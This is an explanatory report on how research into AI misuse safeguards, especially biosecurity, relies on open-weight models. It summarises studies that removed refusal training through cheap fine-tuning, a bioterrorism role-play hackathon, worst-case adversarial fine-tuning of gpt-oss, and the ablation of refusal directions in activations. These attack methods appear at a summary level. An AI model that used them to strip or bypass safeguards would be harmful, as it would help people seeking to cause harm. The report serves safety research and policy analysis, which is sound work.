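# How research on biosecurity and AI misuse safeguards depends on open-weight models

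## What does research on misuse safeguards need from a model?

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. Both kinds learn a good deal of biology from their training text, and some of that knowledge could help a person make a biological weapon. Companies and researchers therefore work on misuse safeguards, measures meant to stop a model from helping a user cause harm.

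Biological risk is among the main arguments for keeping weights private. The 2026 policy framework *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* treats biosecurity as the chief worry about open-weight AI. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a mid-2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates, while admitting great uncertainty, that releasing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. It also argues that the benefits of such releases may outweigh the harm, because researchers outside the companies can do safety work on open weights that they cannot do on closed models. The essay is mostly concerned with work on loss of human control over AI, but much of the public research on keeping models from helping with biological weapons also used released weights. *The 2026 Singapore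 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes both that open-weight models are easier to study for safety and that some of them might enable acute misuse even with safeguards. Withholding weights could therefore slow some of the research meant to reduce the risk. How much it would slow depends on what each experiment needs from a model, which varies widely.

### Why an open-weight safeguard has to sit inside the weights

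A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers inside the function, usually billions of them, and anyone who has them needs only fairly standard code to run the model. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Refusal training also happens after pretraining and teaches the model to decline harmful requests, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

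A content classifier is a separate program, often a small model, that screens what users send and what the main model returns, and blocks whatever looks harmful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these filters are very effective at reducing misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

Safeguards outside the model do nothing against someone who holds the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such a user can trivially disable an external filter. The user only has to run the model without it. The developer also can't watch for suspicious requests, close an account or take the model back. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier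 version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

The remaining option is to build safeguards into the weights themselves. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. It can also train the model to refuse, or apply unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make safeguards laborious to remove. Researchers measure success by tamper resistance, which is how much fine-tuning or other modification a safeguard withstands before the blocked capability returns.

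To measure tamper resistance, a researcher has to tamper with the model as an attacker would, which requires its weights. This case for open weights is partly circular, because tamper resistance would be much less useful if there were no open-weight models. But nobody can recall the models already released, and closed developers also frequently adopt techniques and risk mitigations that others developed on open-weight models, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

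### Steps of access

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review that experts from many countries wrote for governments, describes a range of options for releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open. Each step toward full openness gives researchers more access and makes some new safeguard experiment possible.

A person using a chat window can only type prompts and read the replies. That is enough for jailbreaking, the search for wording that gets a model to break its rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that one crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

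A programming interface, or API, lets a researcher's script send thousands of requests and, on many services, fix settings such as the randomness of the output. This makes it practical to run benchmarks such as WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that correlates with dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A chat website is a poor substitute. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a team that had to test GPT-4's mathematics through the website because it had no API access. The team could not set the randomness or find out exactly which version was answering.

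With a fine-tuning interface, the user uploads training examples and the developer trains a copy of the closed model on them. Researchers used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that a handful of adversarial examples weakened the model's refusals, as did a dataset of about 50,000 harmless examples. But the interface limits what researchers can do. Miller and colleagues report that, as of June 2025, it accepted at most 512 megabytes of data unless OpenAI agreed to more, offered three training methods and a few settings, and showed the user only three measures of training progress. OpenAI had cut the data limit from one gigabyte during their study.

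Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. A researcher who can read them can build a monitor that looks for signs of deception or other harmful processing inside the model, instead of relying on the text alone. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider offers access to activations (*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, 2026). Two public research facilities, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, give researchers remote access to the activations of widely used open-weight models. A research group can therefore study activations without owning the hardware, provided someone has released the model's weights.

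Full weights let researchers change any part of a model, and the typical safeguard experiment is the tampering test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned models on text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. At about four characters per token, that could be more than a gigabyte of text, over twice OpenAI's standard limit, and a commercial provider would have had good reason to reject the content anyway.

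The same study also needed an open training stack, meaning weights released with the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, as with Pythia, a family of small research models. It tested whether models resist tampering better if dual-use material never enters their pretraining data. This required filtering a dataset and training on it from the beginning, which can't be done with finished weights alone. Filtering beat safeguards added after pretraining by more than an order of magnitude.

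Permission to download a model is of little use to a research group that cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hosting Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models in early 2025, took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips. The chips alone cost about $200,000, or about $300,000 to run the model at its original numerical precision, not counting servers and electricity. An 8-billion-parameter model that imitated DeepSeek's much larger R1 could run on a personal computer. Price alone leads most university groups to study the smaller model.

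### What researchers have done with open weights

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed papers by hand to see how researchers use model weights. They chose eight open-weight families, from GPT-2 to Llama-3, mainly for popularity and benchmark performance. For each family, they searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers with the family's name in the title or abstract, and took up to 100 of the most cited. They then judged whether each paper's work could have been done through a closed model's interface, using OpenAI's as the standard. Papers that only prompted an open model did not count as needing weights. Of 557 papers, 258 needed weights, or 242 after removing duplicates. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, 137 of which had used one.

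They sorted the papers they found into eight use cases. Five require access to the model's weights, two mostly require it, and one, prompting, does not. A paper can fall under more than one use case.

| Use of the model | Needs weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination of parameters and internal processes | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression into a smaller or cheaper form | Yes | 27% |
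| Other modification | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining on large new datasets | Yes | 8% |
| Combination of several models or their parts | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | No | Not counted |

All 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the model and did almost nothing else with it. None fine-tuned it, so Miller and colleagues searched separately for examples of closed-model fine-tuning and found eight, all on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

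Some of this work, such as compression and hardware benchmarking, is mostly about efficiency rather than safeguards. Fine-tuning matters because it is the standard way to attack a safeguard, and examination matters because it can show what the safeguard does inside the model. In one study in the sample that combined examination with modification, researchers from Singapore identified several layers of Llama-2 and Mistral models that were critical for safety and edited them. The edited models withstood jailbreaks and still performed well on harmless prompts. None of the closed interfaces that Miller and colleagues examined would have allowed the researchers to identify or edit those layers.

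Universities contributed to 87% of the papers that needed weights and companies to 50%, and the two collaborated on 35%. American organisations contributed to about 65% and Chinese organisations to 38%. The academic share is consistent with the idea that open weights help people who cannot afford to pretrain a model, but Miller and colleagues acknowledge that academics also publish more than companies do.

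The sample has limits that matter when quoting it in a policy argument. The percentages describe papers already selected for needing weights, so they do not give the share of all research, or of safeguard research, that depends on weights. A search of titles and abstracts misses papers that use a model without naming it there. The sample covers papers up to 2024 and model families up to April of that year, and does not include unpublished company work. The review also counted direct preference optimisation, a popular fine-tuning method, as needing weights because OpenAI's interface did not offer it at the time, but by June 2025 it did.

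Two larger, automated counts give a better idea of scale. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the main archive of language-processing research. Since 2023, 53.6% of papers have used at least one open-weight model and 47.8% at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, with many using both. The median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched across the sciences and found 157,446 papers that used language models. In the first half of 2026, 87.2% of the papers that used several model families included an open-weight one. Qwen appeared in 62.1% of them and Llama in 41.3%, so the weights that researchers use are increasingly Chinese. However, both counts measure use rather than need, because a paper that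 only asks Qwen a few questions counts the same as one that examines its internals.

### What a closed model leaves uncertain

A prompting study can run on an open-weight or a closed model, and the CSET taxonomy treats the two as equivalent for that purpose. Michaelov and colleagues think they are not equivalent, at least when the researcher wants a finding to hold beyond the day of the experiment. They see three problems with closed models, which they define as systems that take in text, do something hidden with it and return text.

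One problem is versioning. Providers can change a model without changing its name, and they don't always announce the change. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60%. Providers also retire models, and results on a retired model can't be checked. Dong and colleagues found that, among papers that used a closed model from the three big companies, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the provider had deprecated by June 2026, and 34.3% on at least one that it had shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models included an exact version.

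Researchers also need to know which safeguard produced a result. A closed service usually combines a language model with a hidden system prompt, filters, and perhaps web search and other tools. If the service declines a question about a pathogen, the refusal may come from the model's refusal training or from a classifier that blocked the question before the model produced any text. An outsider cannot tell which safeguard worked or, if the refusal disappears a month later, what changed.

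The last problem is that researchers get back only text, while many tests need the probabilities that the model gave to answers it did not choose. For example, a model may decline to answer because it has lost a piece of knowledge or because it has learned not to reveal it. Probabilities over the options of a multiple-choice question can help distinguish these cases, and so can a little fine-tuning. Asking the model how confident it is does not solve the problem, because a model has no direct access to its own output probabilities.

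Michaelov and colleagues draw the consequences in a table, which in slightly plainer words runs as follows.

| What the researcher wants to establish | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| That a behaviour can occur at all | Yes | Yes |
| A candidate solution that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| How a model behaves | Only in principle, with a remedy for versioning | Yes |
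| How models compare | Only in principle, with remedies for versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging by its outputs | Only in principle, with remedies for all three problems | Yes |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging by its internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also take training data or code |

The top row of the table matters more in safeguard research than in most fields. One successful jailbreak of a closed model proves that the safeguards on a system the public uses can fail. Red teams can therefore do useful work on closed models, and Michaelov and colleagues themselves recommend using deployed systems to study the harm those systems do. However, a team's failure to break a closed model in March is only weak evidence that the safeguards will hold in April.

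Much of the difficulty also comes from how companies choose to sell their models. A provider could promise to keep old versions running for some years, host the model without its surrounding tools, or release full token probabilities, as OpenAI once did for GPT-3. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that gives the necessary assurances about versions. Structured access, in which a developer gives approved researchers deeper but controlled access to a closed model, can provide part of what is missing.

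### Three kinds of dependence

People who say that safeguard research depends on open weights may have quite different things in mind, and the policy consequences differ accordingly.

Some experiments require access to a model's weights but can use almost any competent model. For example, the Singapore study of safety layers needed models that refuse harmful requests and whose internals researchers can access, and Llama-2 and Mistral were good enough. Withholding the next generation of weights would have little effect on such work, since copies of the older models will stay in circulation whatever their developers decide. The work would become less useful only if newer models differed from the old ones in ways relevant to the research.

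Other experiments need the weights of a model close to the most capable of the day. They test what a strong model could do for an attacker once its safeguards are gone, or whether a safeguard that holds in a small model also holds in a large one. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. It is less clear how many researchers have done such work. A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that safety researchers had barely touched the full weights of R1 or the related model V3, and had instead used an 8-billion-parameter imitation of R1 and another model with 32 billion parameters. On this view, developers could preserve most of the benefit by releasing only small models. Someone replied that researchers were also using 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and predicted a move towards somewhat larger ones.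 Figures from Dong and colleagues partly support both views. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters appear in by far the most papers, but the 70-billion size comes next, with 4,605. These papers cover language processing in general, and safeguard research may look different.

Data-filtering experiments depend on open data and code, and releasing a frontier model's weights does little to help them. They need a documented dataset, a working training pipeline and enough computing power to train a model from scratch, possibly several times. Projects such as Pythia and OLMo supply the dataset and pipeline at modest scale. The CSET study is the most careful count of what open weights are useful for, but it leaves out this kind of research because none of the eight model families in its sample came with open pretraining data.

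## What did removing safety training from open chat models prove?

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest was the most capable open-weight model at the time, and Meta had invested heavily in teaching the chat versions to refuse harmful requests. Within two days, someone had posted a version of the 7-billion-parameter model without its refusals. Three papers from October 2023, which writers on AI policy still cite, studied how easily refusals could be removed and what that might mean. They established that refusal training is cheap to undo, but the 2023 evidence on whether undoing it makes a biological attack more likely was weak.

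### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request, even though the original safety training had used thousands or millions of examples.

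Ten examples with no explicitly toxic content had a similar effect on both models, so a provider can't protect a fine-tuning service just by screening uploads for harmful text. Ordinary datasets also weakened the refusals, though less. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren could damage its safeguards without noticing. Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publishing and called for better safety protocols for custom fine-tuning of open and closed models.

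Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tested whether a small budget was also enough to remove safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model. They used LoRA, a common low-cost form of fine-tuning, on one graphics processor and spent less than $200. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the altered model refused 5. Fine-tuning changed the model's score from 62% to 63% on a broad knowledge test and from 82% to 83% on a common-sense reasoning test, so it removed nearly all the refusals without making the model noticeably less capable. The method also worked on the two smaller Llama 2 chat models and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

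These results measure the models' willingness to answer, since an answer counted as compliance whether or not it was correct. A program did most of the counting by searching for stock phrases of refusal, and a human reader checked the answers on one of the two tests. Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that the misuse risk from models of that generation was limited, but they expected later models to be much more dangerous. They urged developers to test what fine-tuning could do to a model before deciding to release it. They withheld their altered model, dataset and exact method.

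Neither paper was specifically about biology. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied biological misuse directly in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Most of them worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. They asked 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play bioterrorists who were open about their intentions. The participants' task was to find out whether they could obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because it killed tens of millions but would probably not spread now, since most people have some immunity to its descendants.

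Each participant had two models side by side. One was the ordinary Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters, which the paper calls "Base". The other was "Spicy", a version whose refusals an outside developer had already removed for about $200. Gopal and colleagues estimated that training such a model from scratch would cost $3–6 million. They also spent about $20 fine-tuning Spicy further on virology papers, which did not appreciably change its accuracy.

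The sessions lasted one to three hours. Base rejected nearly all the openly malicious requests, while Spicy nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found Spicy much more useful. The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list of the key information needed for several routes to the virus. No participant gathered enough for any route, though one came very close. Spicy also invented facts and citations, which wasted a good deal of the participants' time. Spicy could supply the information participants had missed when the researchers asked for it themselves. But unlike a novice, the researchers knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer.

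Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of sufficiently capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the models' safeguards were. They proposed making developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, liable for catastrophic damage, rather than banning release. These developers would have to carry insurance against such damage, somewhat as owners of nuclear power plants do. A model with no dangerous biological ability would be cheap to insure.

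### The missing comparison with web search

All participants had both models and could search the web, so there was no group with web search alone. The hackathon could therefore show that a model without refusals gave more information than one with them, but not that either model taught participants more than they would have found without it.

Critics noticed this quickly. *Public Weights?* (2023), a personal post by a colleague at SecureBio, praised parts of the paper but found it undecided about what it was communicating. *Propaganda or Science*, a LessWrong essay about the evidence linking open models to bioterrorism, called the paper "more advocacy than science". It argued that a convincing case would have to show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. For nuclear weapons, the essay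 says, the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium rather than knowing the physics. If biological weapons are hard to make mainly because of the laboratory work or materials, a model that only explains things makes the task little easier.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a model summarises difficult material and helps a person judge quickly whether a plan is feasible, and that people attempt more when a task looks easy. They did not claim that models reveal otherwise unattainable information. Their argument is plausible, but it concerns speed and encouragement, and a search-only group would have been the natural way to test it.

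One of the authors, replying to critics online, agreed that such a group would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had considered including one but decided against it. The author also accepted that the paper does not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by its conclusion about future models. The author argued that a good model is like a cheap expert tutor, and that anyone who expects AI to speed up ordinary biology should expect it to help with weapons too. A critic answered that most of the questions a tutor would help with are harmless in themselves, and that closed models answer them too.

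That last objection matters for policy because it concerns what refusals can achieve. If the help comes mainly from ordinary laboratory advice, keeping weights private does little unless closed models also restrict that advice, but refusals and the ability to keep them in place are more useful if the help comes from a few plainly dangerous answers. The hackathon results don't show which is true. Participants announced their malicious purpose to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, whereas a real attacker would have good reason to hide it.

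### Marginal risk

Cheap removal of safety training creates a biological danger only if several other conditions hold. The altered model must provide information that is useful for an attack and accurate enough to act on. The user must lack an equally good source and be able to do the practical work. Lermen and colleagues showed that a model keeps its general abilities after its refusals are removed, and Gopal and colleagues gave some evidence that Llama 2 contained the relevant knowledge, mixed with errors. The 2023 experiments did not test the other conditions.

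*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that no one should be able to download the most capable systems, partly because safety training has been removed from open models for a few hundred dollars. It reasons that a safety evaluation of the released model reveals little about the modified copies people will make. This is a good objection to evaluations that only count refusals, but it doesn't show that the modified copies are dangerous, which depends on what they can do.

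What is missing is usually called marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, takes the concept from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues and notes that it is hard to apply because researchers need to agree on what to compare the model with. A new open-weight model may add a great deal of risk compared with a search engine, less compared with a closed model that an attacker can jailbreak, and almost none compared with another open-weight model from the month before.

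The choice of comparison can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly better at biology than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the tenth model is far more capable than anything available at the start. A release decision therefore also needs an estimate of absolute risk, meaning what the model would let an attacker do regardless of what else is available.

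### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

By 2025 the forecast in Gopal and colleagues' paper looked better than their experiment. In July OpenAI began to treat ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as having "High" biological capability, which OpenAI defines as the ability to give novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. The following month OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, and it needed to know whether someone could modify that model to reach High capability.

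Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to do this themselves before the release. They objected that earlier open-weight developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused, although a determined attacker would use an altered one. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, much larger than in the 2023 studies, but without the means to build an equally good model from scratch.

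The team made three altered versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. One had lost its refusals but kept its general ability. Another had also been trained further on biology, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and using a web browser. The third was trained on hacking challenges, with little effect. The team compared the biology-trained version with a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's closed model o3, which had no refusal training, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio helped run four additional tests.

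| Test | What it asks for | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, in multiple-choice form | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
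| TroubleshootingBench | Causes of failure in experts' own unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Knowledge and troubleshooting in virology, molecular biology and related fields | About equal | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing; the other two not tested |

Testing only the released version of a model can mislead. On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. On ProtocolQA, which tests protocol debugging, the altered version stayed below the 54% achieved by an expert at the 80th percentile, even after training aimed at that weakness.

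Most of the improvement in biology came from the loss of refusals and from the browsing tool, so an attacker with a few hundred dollars might get much of what the imagined attacker with millions could. This supports the 2023 worry that refusals do little to protect an open-weight model, but it also shows that the model's underlying ability limited what an attacker could gain, and that expensive further training did not raise that limit very far.

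OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology evaluations, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public, and their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

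The study underestimated what an attacker could already do with the other open-weight models, because the team did not fine-tune them or give them the same tools. This makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison than it was, which strengthens the case that its marginal risk was small. The study may also have underestimated gpt-oss's absolute capability. The training data were limited, more elaborate tools might have helped, and the team did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some other biology data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

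Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon. They did not measure whether novices with the model would get further than novices without it, a gap critics also found in the hackathon. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, although SecureBio's involvement provided some outside evidence. Still, the study came much closer to answering the policy question than the 2023 papers did, because it measured what the model could do after an attacker had modified it and compared this with the alternatives.

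Wallace and colleagues warned about small steps that together push open-weight models past the High threshold. They expected even small open models might reach it if progress continued at a similar pace.

### GLM-5.2

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and rated its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish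 the cybersecurity test on it.

An attacker would need to remove almost nothing from such a model. But the refusal result alone is weak evidence of biological danger, since dual-use tasks also have legitimate purposes and a model that declined them all would frustrate many biologists. CAISI's results were less stark. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American reference models, which implies that it blocked some, and that it appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. The two organisations probably asked the model different things. CAISI added that users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

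The capability result matters more. In 2025 OpenAI could point out that gpt-oss, even in its most dangerous form, was on average no better than a closed model below the High threshold. GLM-5.2 appeared almost a year after OpenAI had begun to treat one of its own systems as High, and was close behind much newer systems. The same kind of comparison would therefore be less reassuring for GLM-5.2, and it still would not show how much the model helps a novice.

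### Which of these findings needed public weights?

Qi and colleagues obtained half of their result from a closed model. Toh and Jain cite another team that removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning interface. Toh and Jain argue that a provider can detect such an attack and cut off access, which is an important security difference from open models. Still, outsiders did not need a model's weights to show that fine-tuning undermines refusals, as long as a company sold fine-tuning and did not block the experiment.

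Lermen and colleagues depended on Meta's release. Meta could have run the same test beforehand, but its paper on Llama 2, which describes the safety training and red-teaming in detail, did not discuss the threat of fine-tuning. Independent researchers ran the test instead, with $200. The weakness they found was serious largely because the weights were public, but two years later OpenAI essentially followed their advice to test altered versions of a model before releasing it.

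The hackathon used public weights as much for convenience as from necessity. The researchers could have studied what people learn from a model without refusals equally well if a company had lent them a helpful-only version of a closed model. Public weights were needed to show that outsiders could produce such a model cheaply, but others had already shown this. The study also lacked a group that used only search, and adding one would have required more participants but no further access to a model.

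OpenAI did not need public weights to alter gpt-oss, because it tested its own model before release. It also did not need them to question its competitors' unmodified models. It would have needed public weights to give those models the same adversarial training. The weights were available, but the team did not have the capacity to do this for every model. SaferAI needed only prompts and replies to count refusals.

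Access to weights matters more when researchers want to know why refusals are so fragile. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo became more compliant after harmless fine-tuning, but OpenAI's interface did not let them see what had changed inside the model. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies the same effect in models' internal activity.

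## What have open models taught researchers about how refusal works?

A little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, but researchers who showed this mostly looked at what the models wrote. To learn what the fine-tuning undoes, they have to see the numbers inside a model while it processes a request, change some of them and observe the effect. Open-weight chat models let researchers outside AI companies do this. Those researchers found that refusal depends on a surprisingly small part of a model's internal activity, and they used that finding to build new defences.

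### A concept as a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, it represents every token by a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the token's activations. Each layer adds something to these numbers, and the model computes its next token from the final list.

A list of numbers is also a point in space. Suppose, using only two numbers, that English sentences produce points near (1, 1) and French sentences produce points near (4, 3). The arrow from the English group to the French group goes three steps right and two up. If a researcher moves an English sentence's point along that arrow during the computation and the model then replies in French, the arrow is a "French" direction. Moving the point at right angles to the arrow, say two steps left and three up, should not change the language, though it might change something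 else, such as the topic. Researchers need to intervene in this way because an activation can track a concept without affecting the output.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many directions. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

### One refusal direction, with complications

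In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each one largely depended on a single direction in the model's activations. Erasing that direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because the result held across 13 models, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. It may also help explain why refusals are so easy to remove, since much of the effect of safety training seems to depend on one narrow feature, and erasing that feature leaves the knowledge needed for a harmful answer in the model.

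It was less clear whether the direction represented the judgement that a request is harmful or only the decision to decline it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for each. They showed the model harmless instructions and asked whether each one could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though that push normally makes a model refuse.

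This separation helps explain some jailbreaks, which suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that reads the harmfulness signal directly. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harmfulness signal also remained after fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful instructions. Like other external filters, Latent Guard does not stop an attacker who has the weights.

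Anthropic's researchers offer a different interpretation in a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on their Transformer Circuits Thread. They suggest that the direction found in earlier work may represent harm in general rather than refusal specifically. They add that Haiku may simply have had stronger safety training than the models in those studies. Because Haiku is a closed model, researchers outside Anthropic cannot check by running Zhao and colleagues' test on it.

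Other work has challenged the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and found cones of directions, in which any direction between certain boundary directions also controls refusal. They also found several directions that work independently. They counted two directions as independent only if intervening on one left the other unaffected, because later layers can mix two directions together even when they are at right angles.

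Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They compared 11 kinds of refusal and related responses, including refusals of dangerous requests, replies to incomplete questions and mistaken refusals of harmless prompts. The directions for these responses typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect: the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction can therefore control how often a model refuses, even though the mechanism behind refusal has many parts.

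The English refusal direction does not always carry over to other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that it closely matches the Belarusian direction but diverges substantially from those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba. Refusal can also fail without anything acting on its direction. According to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), giving a Llama or Qwen model a compliant persona suppresses refusal, even though the persona and refusal directions are only weakly opposed (cosines of −0.18 and −0.28). A defence that protects only the English refusal direction would address neither problem.

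### Defences that work on activations

If a jailbreak gets a model past its refusal training, the processing that produces the harmful answer is still intact. Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced, targets that processing. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on two sets of text. For a harmful text x, training minimises

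max(0, cos(new(x), old(x)))

where old(x) and new(x) are the activations of the two copies at chosen layers. This reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, so the later layers no longer receive the pattern they would have turned into a harmful answer. For ordinary text, training minimises the distance between new(x) and old(x), which preserves the model's normal behaviour. The approach grew out of RMU, a method for unlearning hazardous knowledge.

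Zou and colleagues tested circuit breaking on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama. Scores on a standard conversation test barely changed. The protection was weaker for categories of harm unlike those in the training data, so a developer worried about biological misuse would benefit from including biological examples. The tests did not include fine-tuning attacks, which someone with the weights could also carry out.

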